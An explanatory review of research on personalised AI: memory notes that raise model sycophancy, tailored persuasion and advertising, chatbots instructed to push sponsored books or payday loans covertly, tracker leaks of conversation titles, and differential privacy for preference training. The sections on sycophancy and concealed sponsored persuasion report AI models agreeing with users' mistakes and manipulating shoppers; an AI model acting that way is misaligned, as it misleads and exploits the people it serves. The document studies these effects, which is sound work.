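Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, offer an explanation of why notes can do more harm than full conversations. In their benchmark, MIST, an invented user expresses a misconception in a chat, and the model later faces a multiple-choice question on the same point. The researchers compared giving the model the whole chat with giving it notes from one of three commercial memory systems. They counted how many of the questions that a model had answered correctly without context it now answered with the user's mistake. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

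| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full chat | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

All five models in the study became more sycophantic with memory. On moral questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's sycophancy rate rose from 1.6% to 40.2% with Mem0, and Kimi K2.5's reached 69.8%.

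The full chat includes any objections the assistant made, but Mem0 mostly extracts what the user said, so a note may preserve the misconception and drop the correction. Two comparisons support this. Mem0's rate was almost the same whether the assistant in the original chat had supported the user (43.7%) or pushed back (42.1%), while the rate for Zep, which keeps more of the assistant's replies, was 24.8% when the assistant had supported the user and 15.7% when it had pushed back. When the user admitted the error in the chat, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%, because the retraction came from the user and so reached the notes.

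The remedies fit the same explanation. A warning that memories might contain misconceptions cut Mem0's sycophancy rate on moral questions from 41.0% to 26.5%. Extracting notes from the assistant's messages as well as the user's cut it to 20.3%, and replacing the notes with a prose summary of both sides cut it to 12.8%. The summary also did slightly better than Mem0 on a test of recall, so less sycophancy didn't mean worse recall in these tests. However, the summaries had no way of updating old information and might become less reliable over a long history.

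MIST plants a misconception in every chat, so its rates don't measure how often memory misleads people in ordinary use. The moral questions may also exaggerate the problem, since a model could read a stored moral belief as a preference it should respect. That objection doesn't apply to *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which put a misleading memory, such as a user recalling from school that the Great Wall is visible from space, before neutral factual questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%, and its rate of sycophantic answers rose from 24.3% to 52.3%. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026), a test of excessive personalisation, suggests a further cause. Models gave retrieved memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question, even after adjusting for length, and memory systems retrieved notes even when none were relevant.

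### Advisers and debating partners

In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) distinguished agreeing with someone's feelings from agreeing with their claims. They gave nine models a short invented description of the user, including details such as age, education and personality, and had GPT-4o-mini compare the answers with those written without the description. If the description made no difference, the personalised answer would win half the comparisons.

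| Role and task | More emotional validation | More hedging | More acceptance of the user's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser, personal questions | 65.8% | 70.0% | 26.8% |
| Adviser, moral judgement | 63.8% | 68.3% | 50.9% |
| Debating partner, user disagrees | not measured | not measured | 72.6% |

As advisers on personal questions, the models became warmer but also more willing to challenge how the user had framed the problem. In debates, they became more open to the user's position. Kelley and Riedl suggest that personal details strengthen the behavior a model's role already calls for, so a model acting as an adviser uses them to diagnose the problem, while one acting as a peer uses them to get along with the user.

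The pattern had exceptions. On personal questions, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no significant rise in emotional validation, and Llama 3.3 70B was not significantly more open to a user who disagreed with it. In ten-round debates, which the researchers ran only with Qwen3 235B, the model did not change sides more often when given a description of the user, but it did so significantly more often when the user's arguments drew on personal experience. The percentages show how often one answer beat the other, not by how much, so a model could reach 70% through many very small changes.

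Kelley and Riedl's moral judgement result seems to conflict with that of Jain and colleagues, who found large increases using dilemmas from the same forum. Their methods may explain the difference. Kelley and Riedl assigned descriptions at random and gave no instructions on using them, while Jain and colleagues used notes on a real person's chats and told the model to personalise. Only Jain and colleagues' setup resembles a product with memory.

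### The newest and broadest test

In October 2026 Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each written to draw agreement from a model that knew about a particular invented user. They marked in advance which claims deserved a challenge, so agreeing with a sound one did not count against a model. Placing the user's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. Another user's profile made little difference, so the profile's content caused the increase rather than its presence. Without a profile, a long conversation that revealed the user's character added only about 2 points. Many unrelated science and coding questions in a row slightly reduced agreement, unlike the unrelated chats in the study of students.

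All 14 models moved in the same direction, by amounts ranging from 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini to 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus, where the effect is too small to matter in practice. The set also included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though newer models have since replaced many of the 14.

A low score on this test may not carry over to a product with memory. In MIST, Sonnet 4.6, from the same generation as Claude 4.6 Opus, was among the models that adopted many more of the user's mistakes once Mem0 supplied the notes. The doubtful claim in the October test is in the message itself, where a careful model can spot it and object, whereas in MIST it comes back later as a stored note, after the objection has been lost.

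## Persuasion and advertising that use personal knowledge

An assistant trained on approval learns to please its users. Advertisers and political campaigns want other things from those users, such as purchases or votes, and a user model could help them get these. Someone who knows that a customer is shy, devout or short of money can choose the argument most likely to work. Researchers have tested whether tailoring arguments this way makes them more persuasive, and their results range from large gains to slight losses.

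### Advertisements matched to personality

Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, ran three Facebook campaigns that together reached more than 3.7 million people. Facebook let advertisers select people by what they had liked but not by personality, so the researchers used the myPersonality data, which paired volunteers' Likes with their personality test scores, to find pages whose fans were unusually extraverted or introverted. They used fans of "Making People Laugh" as a proxy for extraverts and fans of the science-fiction series *Stargate* as a proxy for introverts.

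For a beauty retailer, the researchers wrote advertisements for each personality type and showed both kinds to both audiences. They used the same design for a crossword app, with types based on openness to experience. For a puzzle game, whose likely players tended to be introverted, they compared the company's usual promise of "intense action" with an offer to wind down after a hard day. The table shows purchases or installs per 100,000 people reached.

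| Product | Matched advertisement | Comparison advertisement | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetics | 15 | 10 (written for the opposite type) | 1.54 |
| Crossword app | 661 | 507 (written for the opposite type) | 1.31 |
| Puzzle game | 374 | 324 (the usual one) | 1.15 |

The beauty retailer's gain was large as a percentage but amounted to about five extra purchases per 100,000 women who saw the advertisements. That can still be profitable when an advertiser reaches millions of people cheaply. The matched advertisements attracted no more clicks than the mismatched ones. In the crossword campaign, the gain came from people low in openness, while people high in openness were no more likely to install the app after seeing the message written for them. In both campaigns, part of the gap may come from mismatched messages putting people off rather than matched ones winning them over.

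Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) argue in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity* that the designs do not support firm conclusions about cause because they don't adequately control for other differences between the groups. Facebook's software is a likely source of such differences, since it decides who within a chosen audience sees each advertisement. The crossword advertisement for open-minded people reached 29,277 people in the matching audience but 8,926 in the other. If the software selected likely buyers in each case, it may have selected different kinds of people.

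Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, made this kind of targeting famous. It closed in 2018, after several countries had opened investigations. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, promoted what *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* calls its "ostensible success" at swaying voters through weaknesses inferred from their online data. His account is poor evidence that the targeting worked, because he was selling the service and had no comparable group of untargeted voters. Matz and colleagues said it was uncertain whether a 2016 presidential campaign had used psychological profiles to keep people from voting, as the press had reported. Kosinski, who never worked for the company, told Stanford Graduate School of Business that his research confirmed psychological targeting as an effective tool of mass persuasion. But a few extra cosmetics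 sales are weak evidence of how many votes such a campaign could change.

Writing a separate advertisement for every personality used to be expensive, but language models have removed most of that cost. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz and co-authors tested how persuasive such personalized messages are. In one study, they invited back 297 people whose personality scores they already had. ChatGPT wrote each person advertisements for a weekend in Rome and a pair of Nike shoes, and the researchers compared these with advertisements written from generic prompts. Across the paper's studies, people found personalized messages more persuasive, and the messages also influenced how much they were willing to pay or donate. Much of this evidence is people's ratings of the messages, and a message can seem persuasive without changing what someone does.

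### What personal data add to an argument

Unlike an advertisement, a chatbot can answer objections as they arise. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), a team led by Francesco Salvi had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic demographic information about the person they were debating. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that people agreed more with their opponent afterwards were 81.2% higher than after a debate with another person.

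The same result also appears as a figure of 64.4%, which is how often GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent when the two were not equally persuasive. This figure is easy to misread as the percentage of people who changed their minds after debating GPT-4.

An earlier version of the study, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), compares GPT-4 with and without personal data in an experiment with 820 people. GPT-4 raised the odds of agreement by 81.7% with the data and by 21.3% without them, though the smaller increase could easily have been chance. Dividing one result by the other (1.817/1.213) suggests that the data themselves raised the odds by about 50%. A rough calculation, which assumes that the experiment measured each group equally precisely, gives a range for the true gain from about 4% to more than 100%. Human debaters who received the same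 information did not become significantly more persuasive.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested persuasion with personal data on a far larger scale. They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Models instructed only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.34 points relative to a control group that had no such conversation.

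Some of the models also received the participant's starting opinion and their written reasons for it, and some had further training on data that included nine facts such as age, gender and party. The researchers tried three ways of using such information. On average it added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method in any of the experiments added more than 1 point. Other changes had much larger effects.

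| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word message from it | 3.60 |
| A reward model to choose each reply (open models) | 2.32 |
| An instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Personal information | 0.43 |

The reward model in this study predicted how far a reply would shift someone's opinion, instead of how much the person would like it. At each turn, the language model drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Models were most persuasive when they gave a lot of information, and each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.30 points of opinion change. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Among participants contacted again a month after a conversation with GPT-4o,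 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

The debate study and the larger experiments do not strictly contradict each other, because the debate study's estimate of the benefit of personal data was so imprecise that a very small gain would also fit its results. Hackenburg and colleagues had enough participants to measure a small gain, and they found one. Theirs is the better estimate for a single political conversation.

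### Whether the experiments used the wrong facts

Supporters of tailoring have an explanation for such small effects. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) summarises an argument by Teeny and Matz that demographic facts are the wrong thing to tailor to. If people give little weight to their own age or party, there is no reason for a message that appeals to these facts to work better. On this view, persuaders should instead tailor to deeper characteristics, such as personality or moral values. A man of forty, for instance, may rarely think about his age, but a strong dislike of risk could affect how he reacts to every offer of insurance.

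This would explain why the clearest gains come from advertisements matched to personality. However, Hackenburg and colleagues also gave their models people's own reasons for their opinions, and this made little difference. Those reasons should reveal more about what matters to people than their age does. A fair test would give the same model personality scores, demographic facts or no information, and compare its effect on people's opinions. It would need thousands of participants in each group to detect a gain of half a point.

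Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, asked 400 people to choose between advertisements from a language model and from human experts, both matched to the person's openness or neuroticism. Participants chose the model's advertisements 51.1% of the time. The model can therefore write matched advertisements about as well as human experts do, but because both advertisements were matched, the result doesn't show whether matching helps. In a separate experiment with 800 people, the model's advertisements used general techniques, such as appeals to authority or scarcity, and participants chose them over the human ones by 59.1% to 40.9%.

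Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, asked Americans to divide a ten-cent bonus between themselves and six cancer charities after reading the charities' posts. Some posts were matched to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, some were written for a very different reader, and some were generic. The researchers found that mismatched posts reduced donations in an experiment with 658 people, and that matched posts increased them in another with 642. If both effects are real, a company that personalises from a faulty profile may persuade people less than one that does not personalise at all.

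Yazan and colleagues found that even accurate personalisation can reduce persuasion. They told 407 people in Britain about an invented city that faced flooding, and about experts who wanted to set money aside for the risks of a new flood barrier. An assistant running on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated. It used the same arguments with everybody, but for some participants it explained them in terms of their job, studies or hobbies. The people chosen for this had no prior opinion for the assistant to overcome.

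The assistant reduced confidence in the experts most when it mentioned nothing personal and kept a neutral tone. Referring to the participant's background weakened this effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, as did a warm tone with praise and emojis. When the assistant used both, the effect was about as strong as when it used neither. Neither cue detectably changed what people decided. In every group, more than half of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation.

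The tailoring in this experiment was conspicuous because the assistant announced that it would explain things based on the person's background. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the announcement may have revealed an intention to persuade, or that the extra analogies may have diluted the arguments. Covert tailoring might not have these problems. Yazan and colleagues also point out that personalisation looked like the most effective strategy in three experiments by Lin and co-authors, but no participants in those experiments had received an untailored version. When a fourth experiment included an untailored version, personalisation made no significant difference.

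A single conversation might also be too short for personal knowledge to matter. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to an assistant about their relationships on five consecutive days. One group's assistant had summaries of the earlier conversations, another's had a profile from a long survey, and a third's had no personal information. Participants came to feel closer to the assistant and to find it more useful whichever version they had. Those with a personalised assistant did not regret sharing information any more than those without one, and they accepted no more of the impossible suggestions that the assistant made in a final test.

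After the first day, people with either kind of personalised assistant were less inclined to follow its advice, by about 0.4 standard deviations. The gap narrowed considerably by the fifth day. The researchers suggest that an assistant that seems to know someone too soon may feel intrusive. That can't be the full explanation, because the assistant with memory had nothing to remember on the first day. It was already instructed to personalise, which may have changed its advice in other ways.

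In an exploratory analysis, participants in every group revealed more about themselves each day, and this increased faster with the assistant that remembered earlier conversations. If other studies confirm the pattern, memory could give a company more material for persuasion even where it does not make the assistant more persuasive.

### Signals from the body

Watches and headsets can supply information that the user has not reported and may not be aware of. In *Sensed but Not Told* (November 2026), Wei, Qu and colleagues gave 24 people a virtual reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against one of their opinions. In two conversations, the model received the measurements, along with instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and not mention the signals. Participants learned about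 the sensing only after the second conversation.

While the sensing was still secret, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it did not. Across all four conversations, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without. After people learned about the sensing, its effect on the persuasiveness ratings shrank from 1.42 to 0.33 points. The drop may be due to the disclosure or to these conversations always coming last.

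The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the bodily signals. When the researchers withheld the measurements, they also removed the instructions to infer the person's state and choose a tone, and either change could have mattered. GPT-4 Turbo also asked fewer questions and argued in a more declarative style when it had the signals and instructions. A better comparison would keep the instructions and supply another person's heart rate. The study had only 24 participants, so the size of the effect is also very uncertain. The results justify more research into secret sensing, but they don't yet show how well it works.

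### The sponsored-book experiment

Political arguments try to change opinions that people already hold, whereas a shopper who asks for a recommendation is often undecided and wants guidance. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, studied this situation with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each participant chose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. The researchers randomly designated one in five of the displayed books as sponsored, without telling participants.

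The researchers assigned people to one of five versions of the shop. In one, participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. In the others, they talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2. The first chatbot showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. The researchers instructed the second to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. The third had the same instructions, but participants received a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book. The researchers instructed the fourth to persuade subtly and hide the persuasion.

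Afterwards the researchers asked whether the shop had favoured any books, and if so, which ones. Detection accuracy is the share of the books a person named that were sponsored, and it is zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
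| Chat with active persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Active persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Placing sponsored books at the top of a search page barely raised that share, and switching from search to chat made no significant difference. Telling the chatbot to persuade shoppers raised the share to 61.2%, with no significant differences between the five models. The chatbot's persuasion therefore led about four in ten shoppers to choose a sponsored book when they would not have done so on the search page.

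Concealing the persuasion made it less effective but harder to detect. Only 14.6% of people in the concealed group thought there had been any bias, compared with 22.3% when the chatbot persuaded openly. People who noticed the open persuasion could usually identify the sponsored books, so the low detection scores mostly reflect people who noticed nothing. The concealed version clearly fits the definition of manipulation as covert influence that bypasses a person's judgement. It is less clear that it harmed anyone, since the sponsored books were no worse than the others.

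The difference between 61.2% and 55.5% was not statistically significant, but that does not prove that labels are useless. By a rough calculation, the results are consistent with anything from a reduction of about 12 percentage points to an increase of one. The two figures also came from separate studies a few weeks apart. Most people chose a sponsored book despite a warning and a label. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports a similar result for political advertisements matched to openness. A label marks a product as sponsored but does not indicate that the chatbot is also playing down the alternatives.

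Playing down the alternatives seems to have mattered more than praising the sponsored books. When the chatbot persuaded openly, it wrote about 67 more words on each sponsored book than on each of the others, and it used superlatives or emotional language for almost all the sponsored books. But caveats about the other books and flat, brief descriptions of them were more strongly associated with sponsored choices. Appeals to readers' stated tastes were also associated with these choices, though less strongly. The researchers did not vary these tactics at random, so some readers who prompted them may already have been easier to persuade. The chatbot rarely made outright false claims.

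Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups, so the persuasion did not leave people with books they obviously didn't want. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that had faced active persuasion, and hardly at all in the search group. Most people who had chosen to keep their book still kept it. However, a dollar is a weak test of regret, and nobody was spending their own money. The stakes would be higher with a loan or a medical product.

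### Conversation without a profile

The researchers in the sponsored-book experiment picked the sponsored books at random instead of matching them to readers, so the result did not depend on stored profiles. They note that an advertiser who did match books to readers might achieve even more. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message, even without personal data. Rules that limit only what companies know about people would therefore do little to restrict a powerful form of influence.

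Personal knowledge is still relevant. A reader who asks for a short, funny novel to take on holiday has told the chatbot which arguments will work. That knowledge is more recent and more useful for the sale than the reader's age or a personality score, and the reader volunteers it. The chatbots used it often. With active persuasion, they appealed to the reader's preferences 65 percentage points more often when describing sponsored books than when describing other books.

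The experiment also does not show how much of the effect required a conversation. The search page used each book's original description, while the persuading chatbot wrote its own. A page with equally one-sided descriptions and no chatbot might have sold many more sponsored books too. The comparison between the two neutral versions shows that a chat window alone has little effect. To separate the effect of conversation from that of one-sided writing, researchers would need to add a search page with the chatbot's descriptions.

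### Asking for a table first

Shoppers may be able to protect themselves with a simple request. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeats and extends a test by Wu and co-authors in which a language model acts as a travel assistant. The model's instructions mention that certain airlines are sponsors. It then receives two flights to Mumbai on similar schedules, a sponsored one for $1,200 to $1,500 and another for $500 to $700. Ten open models recommended the expensive flight 46.9% of the time on average, and two older OpenAI models did so 53.0% of the time.

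When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, these rates fell to 1.0% and 0%. A table puts the two prices side by side and leaves less room for the caveats and faint praise that steered people in the book experiment. The models also have to list the facts before making a recommendation, which may make it harder to recommend a flight at twice the price.

The test involved no real shoppers, and the right answer was unusually clear because there were only two options and one cost half as much as the other. In a table of novels, no column would show which one to buy, and a model with firmer instructions to sell might fill in the table selectively. Users also have to suspect a problem before they think to ask, and most of the book buyers didn't suspect one.

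Comparing products is less useful when the product itself is the problem. In another test, the user described financial distress and the sponsors were payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted such loans in all 200 trials, and the ten open models did so in 95.8% of theirs. Maier and colleagues conclude that neither better-informed users nor price-comparison sites would solve this problem, which leaves changing how the models are trained.

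### Advertising in current assistants

Google extended advertisements to the AI summaries in its desktop search results in May 2025, and Maier and colleagues report that OpenAI began piloting them in ChatGPT in January 2026. Within about six weeks, the pilot was reportedly earning at a rate of $100 million a year. *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, by Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI also worked with Criteo, an advertising technology company, on a pilot for American users of the free version.

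When OpenAI introduced the advertisements, it said that it would match them to the user's current conversation, label them and keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers. It also said that advertisers would not influence the answers or see the chats. Of the five versions of the bookshop, this arrangement is closest to the chat that placed sponsored books first and described them neutrally, which had a small effect on choices. The main risk in the experiment came from instructions to the model, which a company could add without changing anything visible on the screen.

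Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI features to choose the posts and advertisements they see on its other services. It said that it would not use conversations about certain sensitive subjects, including health, religion and political views, to select advertisements. A person who asks the assistant about hiking trails may see advertisements for boots days later in a different app, without connecting the two.

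The advertiser does not need to receive the conversation in either case. It describes the customers it wants or supplies an advertisement, and the platform matches the advertisement to users. Matz and colleagues used Facebook this way to reach introverts without learning anyone's name. This arrangement protects users from having their chats sold to advertisers, but not from being influenced through those chats. In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, people were much less comfortable with inferences used for advertising than with inferences used to improve later conversations, and the company that holds the conversation may now be using them for both.

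### Trackers on chatbot sites

Some chatbot conversations reach advertising companies by a less deliberate route. Many websites include trackers, small programs from companies such as Google and Meta that report what visitors do. On a shopping site, a tracker may read the page title to identify which product someone looked at. Chatbot sites often give each conversation its own page, with a generated title that summarises what the user asked. A tracker that reads page titles therefore collects a summary of the conversation.

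Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, tested the websites of 42 chatbots in May 2026. They created accounts and typed the same prompts into the general chatbots, including a question about the weather and a request for a dentist in a named neighbourhood. They asked the education, health and legal chatbots questions suited to each subject. They recorded everything the browser sent out, and also used a modified browser that logged which program read which part of the page.

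| Type of chatbot | Tested | Sent conversation titles to trackers | Sent full prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 25 | 13 | 4 |
| Education, health and legal | 17 | 8 | 5 |
| Total | 42 | 21 | 9 |

Some of the leaked text was highly personal. Health chatbots passed on a prompt that began "I've been feeling really anxious", and legal chatbots passed on questions about a user's immigration status. Passing on this text clearly breaks the norms under which people would share such things, even if nobody at the company intended it.

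Many sites also sent trackers the user's email address, which can attach a name to the conversation. Of the 21 chatbots that leaked titles or prompts, 19 also sent the address to at least one tracking company. For 15 of them, the same company received both the address and the title or prompt. AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, sent the title and the email address in the same request to Meta and to ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Most education and legal sites scrambled the address into a fixed code, but a company that already has the address can compute the same code and match the two.

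These findings cover only what the sites sent. Google or Meta might discard a title, store it or use it to select advertisements, and the researchers could not see which from the user's browser. They usually ran only one session with each kind of account, so they may have missed some leaks. They also accepted every cookie request, so they may have found leaks that a more cautious user would avoid. They chose the specialised chatbots because their subjects were sensitive, so those chatbots are not a representative sample.

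Oliveira and colleagues examined fewer services, nine well-known assistants, but included phone apps. They found at least one advertising or tracking company on every assistant, and 44 outside companies in all. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps disclosed material from conversations, including web addresses, titles, prompts and screenshots. Several services also published conversations at web addresses that anyone could open, so a tracking company that received only the address could read the entire conversation.

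Oliveira and colleagues found that some trackers started only after a user accepted optional cookies. But a user who refuses them still can't tell from the chat window which companies receive conversation titles. The companies that run the chatbots have more control than users do. In May, ChatGPT was sending conversation titles to Meta and Grok was sending them to Google, but both sites had removed the trackers by the time Bekos and colleagues began more detailed tests of how the leaks worked.

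## Technical protection of preference data

Removing a tracker stops text from leaving a website but doesn't protect the choices a company has already collected and wants to train on. The attack on DPO models showed that those choices can leave traces in the finished model. Differential privacy limits these traces by adding randomness, so that nobody who sees the result can tell with confidence what any one record contained.

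### What epsilon means

Let $M$ be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as a training run. It is differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set of possible outputs $O$,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in O]+\delta$$

Under differential privacy, changing one record can make an outcome at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely, apart from a small allowance $\delta$ for rare failures, often around one in 100,000. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a stronger guarantee but requires more noise.

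By Bayes' rule, $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy limits what an observer can learn about one record. When $\delta = 0$, seeing the output can multiply the odds on a fact about that record by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. For example, an observer who starts with even odds on which of two answers a person preferred can reach odds of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ to 1.

| Epsilon | Largest change in the odds | Highest certainty from an even start |
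|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 62% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 88% |
| 3 | 20 times | 95% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% |

These are worst cases, and a real attacker may learn far less. But at an epsilon of 8, the guarantee alone rules out very little.

Two rules make epsilon practical to use. Further analysis of a private output causes no additional privacy loss, as long as it doesn't use the original data again. When the same data is used repeatedly, the epsilons add up, so three uses at 0.5 each total 1.5.

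### Randomised response

The simplest private procedure uses only a coin. Suppose a streaming service wants to know how many subscribers would like more programmes about living with depression. Answering "yes" may suggest that a subscriber is ill, so each subscriber tosses a coin in private. They answer truthfully if it lands heads, but if it lands tails they toss again and answer "yes" or "no" according to the second toss.

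The answer is true with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. A "yes" is therefore three times as likely from someone who wants the programmes as from someone who doesn't, so $e^{\varepsilon} = 3$ and $\varepsilon = \ln 3 \approx 1.1$. For any $\varepsilon$, the probability of a true answer is $e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$.

If a share $t$ of subscribers really want the programmes, the share who answer "yes" will be about

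$$\tfrac34\,t+\tfrac14\,(1-t)=\tfrac14+\tfrac12\,t$$

So if 60% of subscribers say "yes", 70% actually want the programmes. Out of 1,000 subscribers, 700 want them and 525 of those say "yes", while 75 of the other 300 say "yes" because of the coin.

The service has learned about the group, but each answer stays deniable because one "yes" in eight is false and nobody can tell which. Without reading a subscriber's answer, the service would have estimated a 70% chance that their true answer was "yes", and reading a "yes" raises that to 87.5%. Differential privacy limits only how much reading the answer can change the estimate. Because some answers are false, the service needs, by a rough calculation, between four and five times as many subscribers to estimate the share as accurately as it could from honest answers.

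### Recommenders

In 2009 Frank McSherry and Ilya Mironov applied differential privacy to the Netflix ratings, a year after Narayanan and Shmatikov had shown how to re-identify subscribers in them. They split a recommender into two stages. The first uses everyone's ratings to compute averages and correlations between films, then adds noise to both. The second combines the noisy results with one person's own ratings to recommend films to that person. Several leading methods from the Netflix contest could be adapted this way and still predict ratings better than Netflix's own system.

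The second stage adds no noise, because recommendations that hardly depended on a person's ratings would not be personal. The design therefore protects subscribers from each other and would weaken attacks on "customers also bought" lists. But the service itself still has everyone's ratings and whatever it can infer from them.

*RAID* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) hides a trait in the list of numbers that a recommender learns for each user. It changes the training so that the lists for men and women, for example, end up with the same distribution. On a million film ratings, a classifier could tell users' sex from ordinary lists with 70% to 75% accuracy, depending on the recommender. With RAID this fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Adding noise to the finished lists was less dependable and left the accuracy at 73% on one of the three recommenders. However, RAID hides only traits the developer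 chooses in advance, and the developer must know those traits for the users in the training data.

### Hiding which answer someone preferred

Language models are harder to train privately. The standard method caps how far each example can move the model, then adds noise to each of the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* on a model with 3 billion parameters, using the human comparisons in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. Training took six times as long as ordinary DPO. Even with a very weak guarantee (an epsilon of 16), the model ranked only 55% of test pairs as people had, compared with 64% for ordinary DPO and 50% for guessing.

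The paper's own method, PrivDPO, treats the prompt and both answers as public and hides only which answer the labeller preferred. Because it protects less, it needs less noise. It suits tasks such as rating summaries of public Reddit posts, where the choice is the only sensitive part.

PrivDPO relies on the fact that, in the DPO formula, the text alone determines the line along which each update pushes the model. In the landlord example, that line runs from the lecture to the letter. The labeller's choice affects only which end the update pushes the model towards and how strongly, so only these need noise.

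At the start of training, ordinary DPO pushes towards the chosen answer with a strength of 0.5. With epsilon at ln 3, PrivDPO pushes with a strength of 1, towards the chosen answer three times in four and towards the rejected answer the rest of the time. The average push towards the chosen answer is still 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If the labeller had preferred the lecture, the same two pushes would have been possible, with the odds reversed. Someone who sees a push towards the letter therefore has only three-to-one evidence that the labeller chose it.

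In general, if ordinary DPO would push with strength $\psi$, PrivDPO uses

$$\tilde\psi=\begin{cases}\psi+\dfrac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1} & \text{with probability } \dfrac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}\\[2ex] \psi-1-\dfrac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where a negative value is a push towards the rejected answer. The average is always $\psi$. Plain randomised response, which flips some of the labels before training begins, lacks this property. With epsilon at ln 3 its average push is $\psi - 0.25$, so learning stalls once the model gives the labeller's choice a probability of 75%.

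The table shows the share of test pairs that each model ranked as people had.

| Model | Flipped labels, epsilon 0.5 | PrivDPO, epsilon 0.5 | Flipped labels, epsilon 1 | PrivDPO, epsilon 1 | Ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 54.6% | 56.9% | 58.8% | 59.8% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 58.6% | 59.4% | 60.3% | 63.6% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.0% | 61.1% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 66.2% |

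Privacy protection lowered scores by one to three percentage points at an epsilon of 1, and by five or six at 0.5. Most figures come from a single run and vary by about a point between runs, so the smallest gaps may be due to chance. GPT-4.1 also compared the models' written answers and, at an epsilon of 0.5, chose PrivDPO's over ordinary DPO's in 40% to 49% of cases.

Jiang and colleagues then trained Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, all at an epsilon of 0.5. These ranked 63.2%, 65.6% and 65.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 55.5% to 59.1% for flipped labels. They did not compare accuracy with ordinary DPO at these sizes, so it is still unclear how much accuracy large models lose when preference data is kept private.

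The advantage over flipped labels in the table comes mostly from correcting for the flips, which a developer could also do with randomised response. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) gives a corrected loss for randomised response that, when applied to DPO, produces the same updates as PrivDPO up to a constant factor.

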